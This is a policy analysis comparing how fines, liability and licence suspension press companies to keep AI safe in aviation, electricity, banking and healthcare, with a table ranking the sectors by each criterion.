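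Aviation software standards call for engineers to trace what a program does back to written requirements, which nobody can do for most of a large neural network's behaviour. The standards therefore keep language models away from critical flight controls without mentioning AI. They can still fail if a company misjudges the danger. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS fault within seconds, so it did not treat such a fault as potentially catastrophic.

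Airlines do use AI on the ground. Alaska Airlines has used a system called Flyways since 2021 to suggest routes that avoid bad weather and save fuel. American rules require both a licensed dispatcher and the captain to sign a release for each scheduled flight, and they may sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely. Human approval is likely to work better here than for hundreds of drug orders a day, because both people have the training and authority to refuse, and the captain will be on the aircraft.

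Victims of air accidents also have a much better chance of compensation than most victims of AI errors. On international flights, an airline owes up to roughly $200,000 for each passenger's death or injury without proof of fault, and to avoid paying more it must prove that it was not negligent. The passenger list identifies almost every victim, and investigators can usually recover flight recorders. A bad route suggestion that only wastes fuel does much less harm than an accident and attracts much less attention.

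### Electricity

Grid operators face high daily fines under rules that were not written for AI. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* gives a current maximum of $1,584,648 per violation per day under one section of the Federal Power Act. The Federal Register's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments* (2016) shows that this penalty covers Part II of the Act. Part II contains the law that made grid standards mandatory after the 2003 blackout.

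A daily fine punishes lasting neglect much more than a brief mistake. At the present maximum, one day's fine for each of the seven violations found after the blackout would total $11 million, less than 0.3% of the lowest estimate of the American losses. But a single violation that lasted a year, such as a failure to trim trees, could cost $578 million. An AI agent that destabilised the grid for six minutes might cost its operator one day's fine, unless the regulator treated the missing guardrail as a violation lasting months.

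The largest recent penalty in the energy sector was for alleged fraud in an electricity market, not a blackout. In April 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay $1.1 billion in penalties and returned profits, according to Troutman Energy Report. That is 44 times what Florida Power & Light paid over its 2008 blackout. A power company would conclude from these cases that misleading the market is more expensive than having unreliable equipment.

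Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The grid standards limit the damage from a wrong forecast, but they do not require a check on the forecasting model. Operators must hold enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of their largest single source of power. They must also assess the state of the transmission grid at least every 30 minutes, and their control room staff must be certified. In 2003, a half-hourly assessment would have given FirstEnergy's operators a chance to notice the problem before their first line touched a tree.

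These guardrails work whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI system makes the mistake, but they depend on a certified operator having time to act. An agent that controlled equipment directly could overload a line within seconds. The reserve might also be too small if several operators relied on the same faulty forecast.

Customers usually pay for their own losses in a blackout. Many American states let power companies limit their liability to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and courts sometimes protect them further. In one case over the 1977 New York blackout, a jury found the power company Con Edison grossly negligent. In another, the state's highest court ruled in 1985 that a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs could not sue the company, because the landlord had the contract for electricity in that part of the building. The court feared that liability to everyone affected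 would be unlimited.

That fear is reasonable, since a company that owed full damages for a regional blackout could go bankrupt and leave nobody running the grid. But limiting damages means that liability gives the company the least reason to prevent the accidents that hurt the most people, so enforceable standards have to supply nearly all of the legal pressure.

### Rules for deployers and information held by providers

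Banks are the clearest example of deployers being responsible for systems they cannot fully examine. SR 26-2 advises a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of any model it buys, but also allows for the seller withholding the code, data and method. The bank can compare the model's outputs with later outcomes, but this reveals little about rare errors, and the bank cannot wait ten years to learn which loans its agent should have refused.

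The same difficulty is more acute in credit law. A lender must state the true reasons for refusing someone, but the provider of a language model may be unable to explain why the model produced a particular answer. Guda and colleagues recorded the messages between their agents so that the lender could see which documents and policies had influenced an outcome without seeing inside the model. This needs nothing from the provider, but the record covers only those messages, which may not give the whole reason.

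A hospital could do something similar by putting a fixed dose limit between the agent and the pharmacy and entering dangerous test orders after every update. It would still need to know when the provider changed the model. Device law gives the FDA much of this information for the products it reviews, but the hospital sees only what the provider and the FDA publish.

DORA goes further than the American rules by requiring European banks to include certain terms in their contracts. If a service supports an important function, the supplier must agree to inspections and audits by the bank and its regulator. A small bank may never use this right against a large AI company, and inspecting a data centre will not show how a model behaves. But regulators could inspect once on behalf of many banks, which would suit a risk that could affect those banks at the same time.

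Transport has less of this problem because the main duties fall on the manufacturer, which has the information. A carmaker must recall its defective software, and an aircraft manufacturer can be fined for hiding how a system works. The problem returns when the manufacturer buys its AI from another company or an airline rents a route-planning system. The airline's dispatcher can still judge a suggested route against the weather and fuel figures, though, without knowing how the model chose it.

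### Which sectors face the strongest pressure

A reasonable order by legal pressure alone, from strongest to weakest, is aviation, road vehicles, banking and markets, electricity, and healthcare. This order gives the most weight to losing permission to operate, because the suspension of Cruise and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX both preceded real changes to the software, while fines mostly came later. Road vehicles would fall to third if driver assistance counted for more than driverless cars. Electricity and healthcare are close, and they would swap places if lawsuits counted for more than fines.

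The sectors rank differently by the threat of cascading failure. Electricity comes first because a fault can cut power to millions of people within minutes. Financial markets come second because losses spread as fast, but regulators can cancel trades and pause the market. Healthcare is third because its shared products reach many patients. Cars and aircraft come last because one crash seldom causes another, although a shared fault can affect a whole fleet.

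A dangerous cascading failure puts pressure on a company only if the company bears some of the loss, as Knight Capital did and FirstEnergy mostly did not. The next table shows how the four sectors rank under each criterion.

| What counts most | Order, from strongest pressure or largest spread to weakest |
|---|---|
| Losing permission to operate | Aviation, road vehicles, banking, healthcare, electricity |
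| Maximum fine for a fault lasting 30 days | Road vehicles, banking, electricity, aviation, healthcare |
| Liability to individual victims | Aviation, road vehicles, healthcare, banking, electricity |
| How far harm can spread | Electricity, banking, healthcare, road vehicles, aviation |
| Share of a large loss that the company bears | Banking, aviation, road vehicles, healthcare, electricity |

The ranking by fines follows from the published maximums, but the other rankings involve judgement. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a carmaker $139 million if it affected at least 5,000 cars, a large bank $75 million at the highest rate and a grid operator $48 million. An airline that made four unlawful flights a day with one aircraft over the same period could owe $9 million, because the regulator can count each flight separately. The device maker's limit would stay at $2.4 million. If the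 violation lasted 88 days, the grid operator's maximum fine would exceed the carmaker's, which would already have reached its cap.

The threat of losing permission to operate is weakest in electricity because a regulator cannot easily shut down the only company that runs a region's grid. The same is true of the only hospital in a town. Regulators can ground one model of aircraft or suspend one robotaxi company because passengers have other ways to travel. People depend on safety-critical services by definition, and the more a community depends on a service, the less believable the threat to close it becomes.

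Company size also changes the pressure within each sector. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviewed 45 articles on AI rules in fields including healthcare, finance and energy, and identified excessive compliance costs for smaller companies as one of three main problems. A $2.4 million fine could close a small maker of medical software but would have little effect on a large technology company. The device cap therefore puts the least pressure on the providers whose products reach the most hospitals.

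Pressure is weakest relative to the possible harm in healthcare and electricity. In healthcare, the mismatch is greatest for AI agents that fall outside medical device law and run in many hospitals at once. Each hospital sees only a few odd errors, few patients file claims, and the AI provider's contract may limit its liability. Liability for harm to one patient can be severe, but nobody faces a penalty in proportion to the total harm across hospitals.

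In electricity, the gap is widest outside the main grid. The federal reliability law does not cover local distribution networks, which connect many of the devices that AI could control, including home batteries and car chargers. If a company's agent managed 100,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each and a fault switched them all off together, the grid would lose 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. The reserve would probably cover one such loss, but it might not cover four if four companies' agents ran on the same model and made the same mistake. No grid standard requires these companies to release updates in stages.
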